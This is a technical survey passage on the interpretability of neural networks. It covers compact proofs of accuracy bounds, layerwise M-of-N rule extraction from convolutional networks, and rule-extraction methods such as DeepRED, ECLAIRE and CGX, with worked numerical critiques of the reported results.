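| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. If the network is right on every simpler sequence containing only the largest token, the final token and one other token from the original, it is also right on the original sequence. The program can therefore check combinations of three tokens instead of four. The proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower.

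The next step reduces computation only about sixteenfold but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Sub-cubic proofs can't cover every combination of three tokens, so they bound parts of the calculation separately, using the worst case for each. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −10. The "mean+diff" trick moves the average effect of the shared variable from one part into the other before taking the minimums, which gives the correct answer of 0 in this example.

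With this trick, the average bound doubles from 34.9% to 70.2%, although the explanation of the network is the same. A loose bound is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, since the algebra may be what makes it loose, whereas a tight bound from a short proof is much better evidence in its favour. Gross and colleagues find that, among proofs of similar length, bounds are tighter for networks whose attention better fits their simplified description. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, this fit accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound.

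### How small errors accumulate

The networks compute attention by multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a much simpler matrix and introduce only a small error. When they instead simplified each matrix before multiplying, each error was also small, but they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The error bound was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

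Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later study of compact proofs, gives a formula for the error from layer to layer:

error bound at layer l = K × (error bound at layer l − 1) + new error at layer l,

where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, more than a thousand times the error added by any one layer. In a real network, many of these errors may cancel out, but a proof needs a reason why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, human-readable reason exists. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, which would give up the strict guarantee.

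### How large a network the proofs reach

Wu and colleagues (2025) applied compact proofs to networks that learn group operations, a family of algebraic tasks. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, they showed that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. But researchers still had to write a proof by hand for each network and task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes automating this step with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers using one shared list of features. The main experiments use a language model that writes simple children's stories. With 33 million parameters, it is about 4,000 times the size of the networks in the 2024 study. The method gives a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer (one of the transformer's blocks of ordinary hidden units), but only a vacuous one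 for the whole model.

Much of the difficulty comes from several features acting on the same unit. The proof tracks only the strongest feature at each unit and treats the others as error, but that feature accounts for only 30% of the total feature strength on average. Training the crosscoder to concentrate on one feature per unit raised this share to 80%, but also increased its reconstruction error by 20%. The errors were still too large for a useful bound on the full model.

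Narrower claims can be proved for larger networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) presents certificates for mechanisms inside transformers at the scale of pretrained models. Each certificate extends an observation on one input to a bounded neighbourhood of that input. Hadad and colleagues likewise limited their verified circuits to small neighbourhoods. These guarantees apply to local explanations and do not establish what the same mechanism does on a very different input. Among these studies, only those on small networks trained for toy tasks obtain useful global bounds for a whole transformer.

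### A worst-case bound and a sampled average

The 2024 study bounds the network's average accuracy over all sequences. Its proofs assume the worst case for the parts they can't explain. Sampling requires no such assumption, because it measures how often the network is right on the sequences tested. For a network with 99.92% accuracy, a random sample of 10,000 sequences would give an estimate within about 0.06 percentage points of the true accuracy 95% of the time. The cubic proof's figure of 95.3% is much further from the true accuracy, but it is guaranteed not to exceed it.

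The cubic proof also guarantees the network's answer for each sequence in the proven 95.3%, because it counts a sequence as correct only after establishing that the network gets it right. A sample of 10,000 leaves more than 99.9% of the sequences untested, and a high score doesn't guarantee the answer to any one of them. The proof leaves 4.7% of the sequences unproven, or about 787,000. The networks get only about 13,000 of these wrong on average, and the proof fails to reach a conclusion about the rest.

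Neither figure rules out rare failures. A proven accuracy of 99.9% would still allow more than 16,000 wrong answers on this task, and they could all involve the same kind of sequence. Both figures also depend on the input distribution, which in the 2024 study gives every sequence equal weight. Sound and complete rules avoid both problems because they hold for each input separately.

Such rules can't be obtained for most large networks, so fidelity has to be measured instead, as d'Avila Garcez and Lamb expected. In the 33-million-parameter model, the proof gave no useful bound, but the crosscoder's fidelity could still be measured. On a scale where 1 means the crosscoder's reconstruction of a layer works as well as the original and 0 means it works no better than deleting the layer's features, the average score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

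## Extracting rules one layer at a time from convolutional networks

Rule extraction methods that search through combinations of inputs become impractical as networks grow. One alternative is to extract rules from a single layer or module and leave the rest of the network unexplained. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), a survey of work that combines logic with neural networks, describes an attempt to do this with deep belief networks, an older type of deep network. Extraction from the first layer was fast and effective, but the rules for higher layers were less accurate.

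In 2019, Odense and d'Avila Garcez tried layerwise extraction on convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. They asked how simple a rule for a hidden unit can be before it stops matching the unit's behavior, and whether this differs between layers.

A convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, at every position in an image. Each position has its own unit, which adds up the weighted pixels in the patch around it. The units for one filter share its weights and together form a feature map. Pooling shrinks each feature map, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Near the output, a dense layer connects each of its units to every unit in the previous layer, and a softmax layer with one unit per class turns the results into probabilities.

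### From a hidden unit to a rule

Rules need conditions that are true or false, but hidden units output a range of values. The algorithm therefore starts by choosing a threshold for the unit it is explaining. It picks the threshold with the highest information gain, which measures how much we learn about the network's predicted label from knowing which side of the threshold the unit is on.

Suppose the network puts 50 of 100 images in class A and 50 in class B, so the uncertainty about an image's class is 1 bit. If a threshold leaves 45 A's and 5 B's on one side and 5 A's and 45 B's on the other, the uncertainty on each side is about 0.47 bits, so the information gain is about 0.53 bits.

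The algorithm then chooses a threshold for each of the unit's inputs, using the information gain about whether the unit itself is on. An input with a positive weight gives the condition "this input is above its threshold". If the weight is negative, the algorithm negates the condition.

Next, it sorts the conditions by the absolute value of their weights, largest first. For each N, it takes the first N conditions and tests the M-of-N rule for every M from 1 to N. It also tests the two trivial rules "always on" and "always off". A unit with n inputs has n(n+1)/2 nontrivial candidates, or 8,256 for n = 128. Without the sorting, there would be about 2 × 10^40 ways to choose a set of conditions and a value of M.

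If every combination of input values can occur, the sorted list always contains the best M-of-N rule. In a trained network, inputs are often correlated, so the list may not contain the best rule. For example, two neighbouring pixels may both have large weights but nearly always have the same value, so including the second adds little to the rule. The search is therefore a heuristic, but it is fast because each candidate can run on a separate processor.

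### Weighing error against complexity

The algorithm returns the rule R with the lowest loss

L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R).

E(R) is the rule's error, the share of test inputs on which it disagrees with the unit. C(R) is the rule's complexity, and β is the weight given to it.

To measure complexity, Odense and d'Avila Garcez imagine writing the M-of-N rule out as an "or of ands". It then has one conjunction for each way of choosing M of the N conditions, and each conjunction contains M conditions, or literals. The total is M × (N choose M) literals. They take the logarithm and divide it by the highest value possible for a unit with n inputs:

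C(R) = log(M × (N choose M)) / log(K × (n choose K)), where K is (n+1)/2, rounded up.

They illustrate the formulas with a unit that has two yes-or-no inputs, x1 with weight 1 and x2 with weight −0.5, and a bias (a constant added to the sum) of 1. The rule is "on if x1 is 1 or x2 is 0", a 1-of-2 rule. The unit's sum is positive for all four possible inputs, so the unit is always on. The rule is wrong only when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, which is one of the four inputs, so its error is 0.25. Written out, the rule has two literals, the most possible with two inputs, so its complexity is 1. The algorithm would never return this rule, because "always on" has an error of 0 and a complexity of 0.

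A more realistic example comes from a network trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Unit 96 in the first layer receives a 5 × 5 pixel patch, so it has 25 inputs. As β increases, the algorithm returns three rules for this unit.

| Rule | Conjunctions | Literals written out | Complexity | Printed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 1,287 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 0.025% |
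| 3-of-4 | 4 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.043% |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13% |

The printed errors are probably fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, which would make the true values 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%. With these values, the formula selects the 3-of-4 rule for β between about 0.05 and 0.63, and the 1-of-1 rule above that. These thresholds fit the β values elsewhere in the experiments, which mostly lie between 0.1 and 1. If the percentages were correct as printed, the algorithm would switch to the 1-of-1 rule at a β of about 0.006.

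The complexity measure is debatable because it counts the literals in a rule's written-out form. "At least 10 of these 20 conditions hold" has 1,847,560 literals when written out, but readers can understand it without doing so. Taking the logarithm reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. As with the parity network, the length of a description depends on the rule language, and the written-out form is a poor language for M-of-N rules.

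### Comparison with an optimal search

A poor rule could mean that no good rule exists for the unit or that the heuristic search missed one. To check, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their search with CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list within set limits on its form. They used three small networks: one that rates cars, one that predicts where proteins are located in *E. coli* bacteria, and one that recognises DNA promoters. The table gives each rule's complexity, its fidelity to the hidden units and the search time.

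| Layer | CORELS | M-of-N search |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, layer 1 | 0.124; 93.4%; 1 s | 0.131; 90.3%; 1 s |
| Cars, layer 1, simpler rules | 0.04; 87.3%; 1,800 s | 0.031; 85.4%; 1 s |
| Cars, layer 2 | 0.079; 99.42%; 1 s | 0.069; 98.6%; 1 s |
| Cars, layer 2, simpler rules | 0.053; 99.05%; 1 s | 0.057; 98.4%; 1 s |
| *E. coli*, layer 1 | 0.287; 92.6%; 10 s | 0.189; 90.2%; 1 s |
| *E. coli*, layer 1, simpler rules | 0.165; 91.6%; 1 s | 0.132; 89.4%; 1 s |
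| DNA promoters, layer 1 | ran out of memory | 0.239; 89%; 700 s |

CORELS was better by 0.65 to 3.1 percentage points, which Odense and d'Avila Garcez call a marginal difference. The difference looks larger when the error rates are compared directly. In the second layer of the car network, the more complex M-of-N rules disagreed with the units on 1.4% of inputs, more than twice the 0.58% for the CORELS rules. Still, the heuristic came close enough to CORELS that, if it works about as well in bigger networks, it is unlikely to be the only cause of a large error there. That condition can't be confirmed, because CORELS already failed on a network with 25 hidden units.

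### Results by layer

The main experiment used three networks trained on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 8 filters, then a dense layer of 128 units and a softmax layer. One network's convolutional layers used ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Another used tanh units, whose output levels off near −1 and 1. The third was an autoencoder, whose first three layers learned to reproduce images without labels before a softmax layer was trained on top of them. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested the rules on 5,000 images.

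Each layer's minimum error was about the same in the ReLU and tanh networks, but the tanh network's rules could be much simpler before their error rose. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that this is because tanh levels off, which may leave each unit with fewer inputs that have a small effect on it. In both networks, the third layer was much harder to describe than the first two. Odense and d'Avila Garcez considered only the final layer's rules both accurate and readable.

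In the autoencoder's second layer, rules with a complexity of 0.144 had an error of 6.1%, slightly better than the tanh network's 6.6% at 0.18. For the simplest rules, the tanh network did better, with 8.4% at 0.048 against 9.6% at 0.053. The autoencoder's third layer was easier to describe than the other two networks' third layers, but its softmax layer had no accurate rules at any level of complexity. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which lists autoencoders among the networks whose softmax layer is "highly explainable".

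Odense and d'Avila Garcez attribute the third layer's high error mainly to its large number of inputs. Many of these are too weak individually to be included in a rule, but together they change a unit's state. They conclude that M-of-N rules have limits that added complexity cannot overcome.

Some of this may be due to the limits of the rule language. Consider a unit with one input of weight 3, five inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 3. It is on if the heavy input is on or at least three of the light ones are. No M-of-N rule describes it exactly, because such a rule counts every condition equally. The best one, "at least 3 of the 6", is wrong for 6 of the 64 possible inputs, or 9.4%. Allowing a single "or" in the rule would remove the error. But a unit with hundreds of unequal weights may have no short description with or without an "or", so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

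### The final layer

Odense and d'Avila Garcez then trained networks on two more datasets, Fashion MNIST and Olivetti faces, and extracted rules from the networks' final layers.

| Dataset | Fidelity, β = 0 | Fidelity, β = 0.1 | Complexity, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Fashion MNIST | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Olivetti faces | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.024 |

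On MNIST, a small penalty made the rules far simpler and lowered fidelity by less than one point. With 128 inputs, a rule with a complexity of 0.7 would have more than 10^27 literals when written out, while one with a complexity of 0.06 would have about 220, roughly the size of a 4-of-8 rule. The final layer therefore seems to depend on only a few of its inputs for each class.

The text gives an average error of 0.013% for the final-layer rules in the main experiment. This is almost certainly another fraction with a percent sign added by mistake, since the table's 98.7% for MNIST implies an error of 1.3%, or 0.013. An error of 0.013% would mean less than one disagreement in the 5,000 test images.

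A fidelity of 98.7% for a single output unit is also less impressive than it sounds, since a rule that always predicts "off" would match the unit for one of ten equally common digits about 90% of the time. Errors can add up across units. If each of ten rules is wrong on 1.3% of images, at least one is wrong on between 1.3% and 13% of images.

One small result shows how much measured fidelity depends on the test inputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez made 1,000 adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to mislead the network. The network classified none of them correctly, but it classified 376 correctly when the most complex M-of-N rules replaced its output layer. This may be a sign, as they suggest, that rules can make a network more robust. But it also means that the rules and the network gave different answers on at least 376 of the 1,000 images, so the rules' fidelity on these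 images was at most 62.4%.

### What the layer scores leave out

The most important limit of these measurements is that every rule takes the network's own activations as input. If a rule for the second layer is wrong about a unit, the mistake doesn't affect the rules for the third layer, because the test gives them the unit's true state. Odense and d'Avila Garcez chose this setup to find out how well each layer can be described without interference from earlier layers. It is a sensible way to compare layers, but the scores don't measure how well the rules would work if chained from the pixels to the label, where errors can build up.

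The rules also can't be chained as they stand, because the algorithm chooses new input thresholds for each unit it explains. One rule may contain the condition "unit 5 is above 0.2" and another "unit 5 is above 0.7", while unit 5's own rule predicts whether it is above 0.4. Odense and d'Avila Garcez note that choosing a single threshold for each unit would solve the problem. This would probably lower some of the scores, since many rules would have to share one threshold.

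The experiment tested only one unit from each feature map, the one whose threshold had the highest information gain. In the Fashion MNIST network, each first-layer map has 784 units, and the rule for unit 96 represents all of them. The units in a map share the same weights, but different parts of a picture contain different patterns, so a rule that works near the top edge, where unit 96 is, may have a different error in the middle.

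Finally, a rule explains only whether a unit is above or below its threshold, so even a perfectly accurate rule may explain little about the network's decision. Unit 96 had the highest information gain in its layer, but the gain was only 0.015, less than 1% of the uncertainty about which of ten equally common labels the network will choose.

### The objection from distributed representations

Many researchers had concluded that extracting rules from hidden units was futile. They argued that neural networks use distributed representations, in which a concept such as "wheel" corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. A rule for one unit would then either be too complicated to read or not describe any particular concept. Odense and d'Avila Garcez trace the idea of distributed concepts to Paul Smolensky's 1988 work and cite Nicholas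 Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton (2017) for the conclusion about rule extraction.

They reply that the question is empirical and that the answer depends on the layer. They found tentative support for the critics in the hidden layers, and accept that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic. But compact rules can describe some parts of a network very well, such as the final layers. They propose using rules for those parts and other methods, such as measures of feature importance, for the rest.

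This is a fair reading of the results, though the final layer is the easiest case for it because each output unit represents a known class by design. The experiment adds that a few of the 128 units in the previous layer are enough to predict an output unit. The critics could reply that training with labels pushes those 128 units to separate the classes. The autoencoder fits this explanation, since its first three layers were trained without labels and its final layer had no accurate rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez left the cause to further work.

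The experiment also tests only half of the objection. A low error shows that a unit has a compact rule, but not that the unit or the conditions in its rule mean anything to a person.

### Predicting the class from one layer

Most later work on single layers instead uses rules that predict the network's final answer directly from one layer's units. In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) applied this approach to VGG16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers, after training it to distinguish three kinds of road scene at a time. They counted a kernel as active on an image if the total activity in its feature map was above that kernel's average for the training images. They then used a decision-tree learner to find rules that predict the network's answer from which kernels are active.

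Rules from the last convolutional layer worked best. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, the network classified 94.8% of validation images correctly. A set of 25 rules, which used at most 33 of the layer's 512 kernels, classified 89.4% correctly. These two accuracies imply that the rules' fidelity was between 84.2% and 94.6%. For other combinations of scenes, the rules were 0.1 to 20.8 points less accurate than the network.

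One of the rules is "if there is a crowd and no grass, it is a street". Townsend and colleagues chose names such as "crowd" by looking at the ten images that activated each kernel most strongly. They assume that each kernel stands for one concept, but acknowledge that this may be false. The fidelity score can't be used to test this assumption, because the score would stay the same if every name were wrong.

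The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar method, NeSyFOLD, whose rules have defaults and exceptions. Large rule sets are hard to understand, so users can train the network itself with a technique called Elite BackProp to keep the rule set small. Good results with this technique would not show that ordinarily trained networks are as easy to describe.

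Researchers have since moved from image networks to language models. In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from each of the six layers of DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter language model, on the task of sorting tweets into four emotions. The rules from layer 1 were right on 38.92% of tweets and those from layer 6 on 80.58%, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. These figures measure accuracy against the true labels, though Geng and colleagues take them as a sign that the deeper rules are faithful to the model. The layer 6 rules and the model could have these accuracies and agree on as few as 61.2% of tweets. Geng and colleagues did measure fidelity on four small datasets without text, where it was between 90.3% and 92.7%.

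*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured fidelity directly on fine-tuned language-model classifiers. The method translates a layer's activity into words from the model's vocabulary and records which words appear for each text. It then fits a rule with 16 of these words as yes-or-no variables. Fidelity averaged 88.8% over six two-class tasks, such as spam filtering and sarcasm detection, when the rules used layers 14 to 23. On three of the tasks, layer 14 alone gave between 83.0% and 89.0%, within 1.8 points of the fidelity from the full range of layers.

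Gao and colleagues also refitted the rule's weights to the true labels instead of the classifier's answers, keeping the same 16 variables, and the average fidelity fell only to 88.7%. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the rule and the classifier both doing the task correctly. The classifier's errors are a better test. On 281 texts that it got wrong, the rules repeated its answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 63.7% after refitting to the true labels and 50.9% for rules based on words in the text itself. So the rules capture something about the classifier's mistakes, but they miss about a third of them.

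The variables' names can also mislead. Only 9.8% of activations came from texts that contained the word used as the variable's name. In one negative film comment, the word "soooo" activated the variable "amazing".

A rule can predict a network's answer from neurons the network doesn't use, if their activity correlates with that of neurons it does use. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) addresses this by testing which neurons affect the model's behaviour. The method starts with a rule that separates inputs on which the model behaves differently. It then disables groups of neurons to find individual ones whose removal flips the behaviour, and learns rules that predict when this flip happens.

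### Describing a layer by the layer before it

In the work on VGG16 and DistilBERT, rules generally improved with depth. A rule from a late layer has less of the network left to account for, because the earlier layers have already mostly separated the classes, so the improvement doesn't mean that deeper layers are easier to explain. Layerwise explanation as Odense and d'Avila Garcez use the term doesn't have this advantage, because it describes a layer's units in terms of that layer's inputs.

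In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to write rules that describe the attention layers of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Their rules describe features found by sparse autoencoders rather than individual units. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature is a direction across many units, so it can capture a distributed representation, and the features are meant to be more meaningful than single units.

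In a typical rule, an output feature is active if the current word is "then" and "if" appeared earlier in the text. About 100 such rules described most features well, but features in higher layers needed more rules and were described less accurately. Some features also needed rules that require a word to be absent, because its earlier appearance suppresses the feature. These rules are easy to miss when looking only at examples that activate the feature.

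Friedman and colleagues tested each feature on equal numbers of active and inactive cases, so a rule that always predicts "off" can't score well just because the feature is rare. However, their active cases were the 100 texts with the strongest activity and their inactive cases had none, so the test leaves out weak and moderate activity, where a rule is most likely to fail. Their analysis also excludes the part of a layer's activity that the sparse autoencoder's features don't capture.

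*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* argues that rules about pixel values may be precise but are likely to be too complicated to be useful. It proposes that users instead query a convolutional network in formal logic about concepts such as objects, shapes and colours. The method links these concepts to the network through concept activation vectors, which are directions in the combined activations of many units. Users choose the concepts, so the queries can cover only the concepts they think to ask about.

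## Joining the layers: rules for a whole network

To get from the input to the network's answer, we have to chain the layerwise rules, applying the second layer's rules to the states that the first layer's rules predict. A mistake in an early layer can then spread to later layers.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose the rules for each layer reproduce its whole state on 98% of inputs. If errors in different layers are independent, and a single error anywhere makes the final answer wrong, then for L layers

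fidelity of the chain = 0.98^L.

If the rules for each layer have a fidelity of 98% and errors in different layers are independent, the joined rules have a fidelity of about 82% for 10 layers and 36% for 50. A fidelity of 90% over 50 layers would require about 99.8% per layer. Even 98% is hard to reach for a whole layer. If a layer has 128 units, each with a rule that is right 98% of the time, and the units' errors are also independent, all 128 rules are right together on only 7.5% of inputs.

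In practice, errors in different layers are not independent, because an unusual input, such as a badly written digit, may cause errors in several layers at once. If all ten layers err on the same 2% of inputs, the other 98% have no errors. In the worst case, no two layers err on the same input, so 20% of inputs have an error and 80% have none. The 82% figure is therefore close to the worst case for ten layers.

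Some errors also have no effect on the answer. In the loan network, suppose the rule for H1 is "on if the applicant has savings", which leaves out income. This rule is wrong for the two applicants who have an income but no savings. One of them has also missed a payment, so H2 is off and the network refuses the loan whatever H1 does. The chained rules therefore give the wrong answer for only one applicant in eight, a fidelity of 87.5%, although the rule for H1 has a fidelity of 75%.

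Experiments with chained rules have nevertheless found losses. The M-of-N rules of Odense and d'Avila Garcez don't fit together because each rule sets its own thresholds for its inputs. Townsend and colleagues avoid this problem in ERIC by giving each kernel a single threshold. They read the network's activity at one chosen layer and derive the states of all later layers by logic. The accuracy of the rules followed that of the original network, but the rules lost information as more layers were chained. Longer chains also involve more kernels and more possible rules, so extraction can become intractable unless the user limits the length of the rules.

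Deep belief networks have a similar problem. They consist of stacked restricted Boltzmann machines, which are two-layer networks that learn from unlabeled data which values tend to occur together. An efficient algorithm can extract rules with confidence values from a single machine. But *Neural-Symbolic Computing* reports a loss of accuracy for the higher layers, and joining the rules of several machines can compound it. This may be because the network's knowledge doesn't divide as neatly between the machines as its design suggests.

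### DeepRED and the growth in the number of rules

With a chain of layer rules, the reader still has to work through every layer. DeepRED, a method from 2016, produces rules that use only the input features. It starts at the output and uses a decision-tree learner to find rules that predict the class from the last hidden layer. A rule might be "if unit 3 is above 0.4 and unit 7 is below 0.1, the class is A". DeepRED then learns rules that predict each of these conditions from the layer before, substitutes them into the original rule, and repeats this until it reaches the input.

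The substitution can produce a huge number of rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each can be satisfied in four alternative ways in the layer before. Choosing one alternative for each condition gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules in place of the original. If each alternative has three conditions of its own, the 64 rules have nine conditions each. Substituting through one more layer under the same assumptions gives nearly 17 million rules. Some will be contradictory or redundant, but in the worst case the growth is exponential.

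Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, observed this growth in practice. On a small artificial task, their version of DeepRED produced 9,150 rules on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 16,000. They attribute the variation to the decision trees, which can change greatly when the training data change slightly. Substitution then multiplies these differences.

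### ECLAIRE: from each layer straight to the answer

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the chain. It learns a separate set of rules for each hidden layer, predicting the network's final answer from that layer's activity. It then treats all of a rule's conditions together as one yes-or-no label and learns to predict that label directly from the input features. If there are four ways to satisfy the three conditions together, the rule becomes four rules instead of 64.

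An ECLAIRE rule therefore involves two approximations, however deep the network is. With the decision-tree learner C5.0, ECLAIRE's worst-case running time grows in proportion to d × N³ × m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N is the number of training examples and m is the largest number of units in a layer.

The experiments ran on a laptop, with a time limit of six hours. The table compares ECLAIRE with DeepRED and with C5.0 trained only on the network's inputs and outputs. Each entry gives the fidelity, the number of rules and the running time.

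| Task | Hidden layers | C5.0, outputs only | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 3 | 53.0%; 1; 0.2 s | 88.1%; 9,150; 391 s | 91.4%; 87; 4 s |
| MB-ER (breast cancer) | 2 | 93.0%; 22; 21 s | 92.3%; 4,141; 329 s | 94.7%; 48; 61 s |
| MB-HIST (breast cancer) | 2 | 89.3%; 13; 17 s | 89.3%; 599; 523 s | 89.4%; 30; 54 s |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 3 | 85.4%; 58; 3 s | 81.0%; 5,143; 708 s | 87.4%; 396; 58 s |
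| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 5 | 94.1%; 151; 87 s | 86.4%; 263; 3,983 s | 94.6%; 1,485; 2,931 s |
| Letters (26 classes) | 2 | 60.3%; 468; 5 s | 4.1%; 16,203; 2,849 s | 55.7%; 1,219; 473 s |

ECLAIRE was faster than DeepRED on every task and at least as faithful. On Letters, DeepRED's 16,203 rules did little better than random guessing. DeepRED had fewer rules than ECLAIRE only on MiniBooNE, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had to prune it heavily to finish in time. REM-D, a later version of DeepRED, took a quarter to three quarters as long as DeepRED and had nearly the same fidelity.

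ECLAIRE compares less favourably with C5.0. Except on XOR, it gained at most two percentage points from the hidden layers, and it did worse on Letters. On MiniBooNE, it needed about ten times as many rules and 34 times as long to gain half a point. The MB-HIST scores are hard to interpret because 91.3% of the patients have the same type of tumour, so a rule that always predicts this type might score about as well.

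The gain on XOR is large because a hidden unit can combine two features, while C5.0 splits on one at a time. The label is 1 if exactly one of the first two features is above 0.5. Splitting on either feature alone leaves an even mix of labels on both sides, so C5.0 finds no useful first split and stops. A hidden unit that responds only when the first feature is high and the second is low, for example, gives C5.0 an easier pattern to find.

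ECLAIRE gives up layerwise explanation in exchange for speed. Its final rules mention only input features, so they don't describe what any hidden layer computes or how one layer depends on another. ECLAIRE uses the hidden layers as extra representations of the training data. The rules also vote on the answer, so a reader can't rely on a single rule, because others may outvote it. With 1,485 rules, a reader would need a computer to work out the result of the vote.

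### When hidden layers help

*CGXPLAIN* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) tested more directly how much the hidden layers contribute. Its method, CGX, replaces the tree learner with column generation, an optimisation technique that searches for accurate rules while penalising the number of rules and the number of conditions.

The first version of CGX learns rules from only the network's inputs and outputs. The second starts with those rules and finds the inputs where their predictions differ from the network's. It then learns rules that predict these mismatches from each hidden layer, rewrites them in terms of the input features, and keeps only those that raise fidelity. The difference between the two versions therefore measures what the hidden layers add.

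| Task | CGX, outputs only | CGX with hidden layers | Gain in fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 92.4%; 3.6 rules | 92.4%; 3.6 rules | 0 points |
| MB-HIST | 89.1%; 5.2 rules | 89.6%; 6.8 rules | 0.5 points |
| MB-ER | 93.7%; 4.2 rules | 94.7%; 5.9 rules | 1.0 points |
| MAGIC | 90.4%; 5.0 rules | 91.5%; 7.4 rules | 1.1 points |
| FICO (credit) | 91.1%; 3.6 rules | 92.4%; 5.1 rules | 1.3 points |

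Hemker and colleagues conclude that hidden layers help mainly on hard tasks. The largest gain is on FICO, where the network predicts whether homeowners will repay their credit and is right only a little more than 70% of the time. FICO is also the only task where the gain clearly exceeds the variation between runs. But the trend is based on five tasks, and the gain doesn't closely follow difficulty. MB-ER has nearly the same gain as MAGIC, although in the 2021 experiments the network was right on 97.9% of MB-ER cases and only 86.3% of MAGIC cases.

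On XOR, the simpler rules disagreed with the network on 7.6% of inputs, so the zero gain there also doesn't mean that they had already captured the network. They matched the true labels on 96.7% of inputs, so on at least 4.3% they were right and the network was wrong. The rules had found the pattern behind the data, and searching through the hidden layers did not make them reproduce the network's mistakes.

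On XOR, CGX reached 92.4% and another rule learner reached 91.3%, both without using the network's hidden layers. C5.0's failure in the earlier experiment was therefore a weakness of that learner, which the hidden layers helped ECLAIRE avoid.

Hemker and colleagues give no running times, but they say the time depends heavily on the number of hidden layers and input features. For very deep networks, they recommend the version without hidden layers.

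### Fidelity and the number of rules

Within one method, more rules usually increase fidelity, but the gain can be very small. On MAGIC, the rule learner RIPPER reached 91.9% fidelity with 152 rules, while CGX reached 91.5% with about seven. ECLAIRE reached 87.4% with almost 400. A large rule set is therefore weak evidence that the network is complicated, because a better search may find a much shorter description.

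Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found some of this excess in their own method. Using half the training data roughly halved both the running time and the number of rules and lowered fidelity by no more than half a point.

Comparisons between papers need care. The ECLAIRE figures in the 2023 study nearly all match those from 2021, so they may refer to differently trained networks. On FICO, the 2023 study gives ECLAIRE a fidelity of 66.5% and an accuracy of 84.9%. These two numbers are probably swapped, since the network and most of the other rule learners had accuracies of only about 65% to 71%. If so, ECLAIRE's fidelity was 84.9%, and CGX's lead was much smaller than it appears in the table.

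Fidelity and rule count also don't measure whether the rules use the same features as the network. If two features nearly always change together, a surrogate can match the network's outputs while relying on the wrong one. Hemker and colleagues checked for this by comparing the features that matter most in the rules with those that two local methods, LIME and SHAP, ranked as important to the network. CGX matched these rankings better than ECLAIRE did. The comparison is useful only to the extent that LIME and SHAP are faithful to the network.

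### Ignoring the layers

Pedagogical extraction has no layerwise rules to join, so errors can't accumulate from one layer to the next. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, published in 1996, grows a decision tree from the network's outputs alone, so the same procedure would work for a network with 50 layers. But a deep network may compute a function that no small tree can approximate.

Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, argue that early successes in rule extraction came from very small problems. On those problems, a tree trained directly on the data was often nearly as accurate as the network, so a tree could also imitate the network well. They think ordinary trees, which test one feature at a time, are too inaccurate to imitate modern image networks.

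In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the soft decision tree, one attempt to make trees more powerful. Each node computes a weighted sum of all the input features and turns it into a probability of going left or right. The tree learns from the network's output probabilities, a technique called distillation, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues class as pedagogical. These probabilities carry more information than class labels. If a network gives one image a 51% chance of being a 7 and another a 99% chance, it labels both as 7s, and the labels don't show how much less confident the first prediction was.

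The nodes of a soft tree are harder to read than those of an ordinary one. For a 28 × 28 pixel image, each node has 784 weights, and a reader has to view them as a picture and guess what pattern they detect.

Hada and colleagues keep the weighted sums but push most of the weights to zero, and they explain only the last part of the network. They trained VGG16, the type of image network also used in the ERIC experiments, to recognise 16 kinds of object. They then trained trees to replace its classifier layers, using the 8,192 outputs of the last convolutional layer as input.

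| Tree | Features used | Test error |
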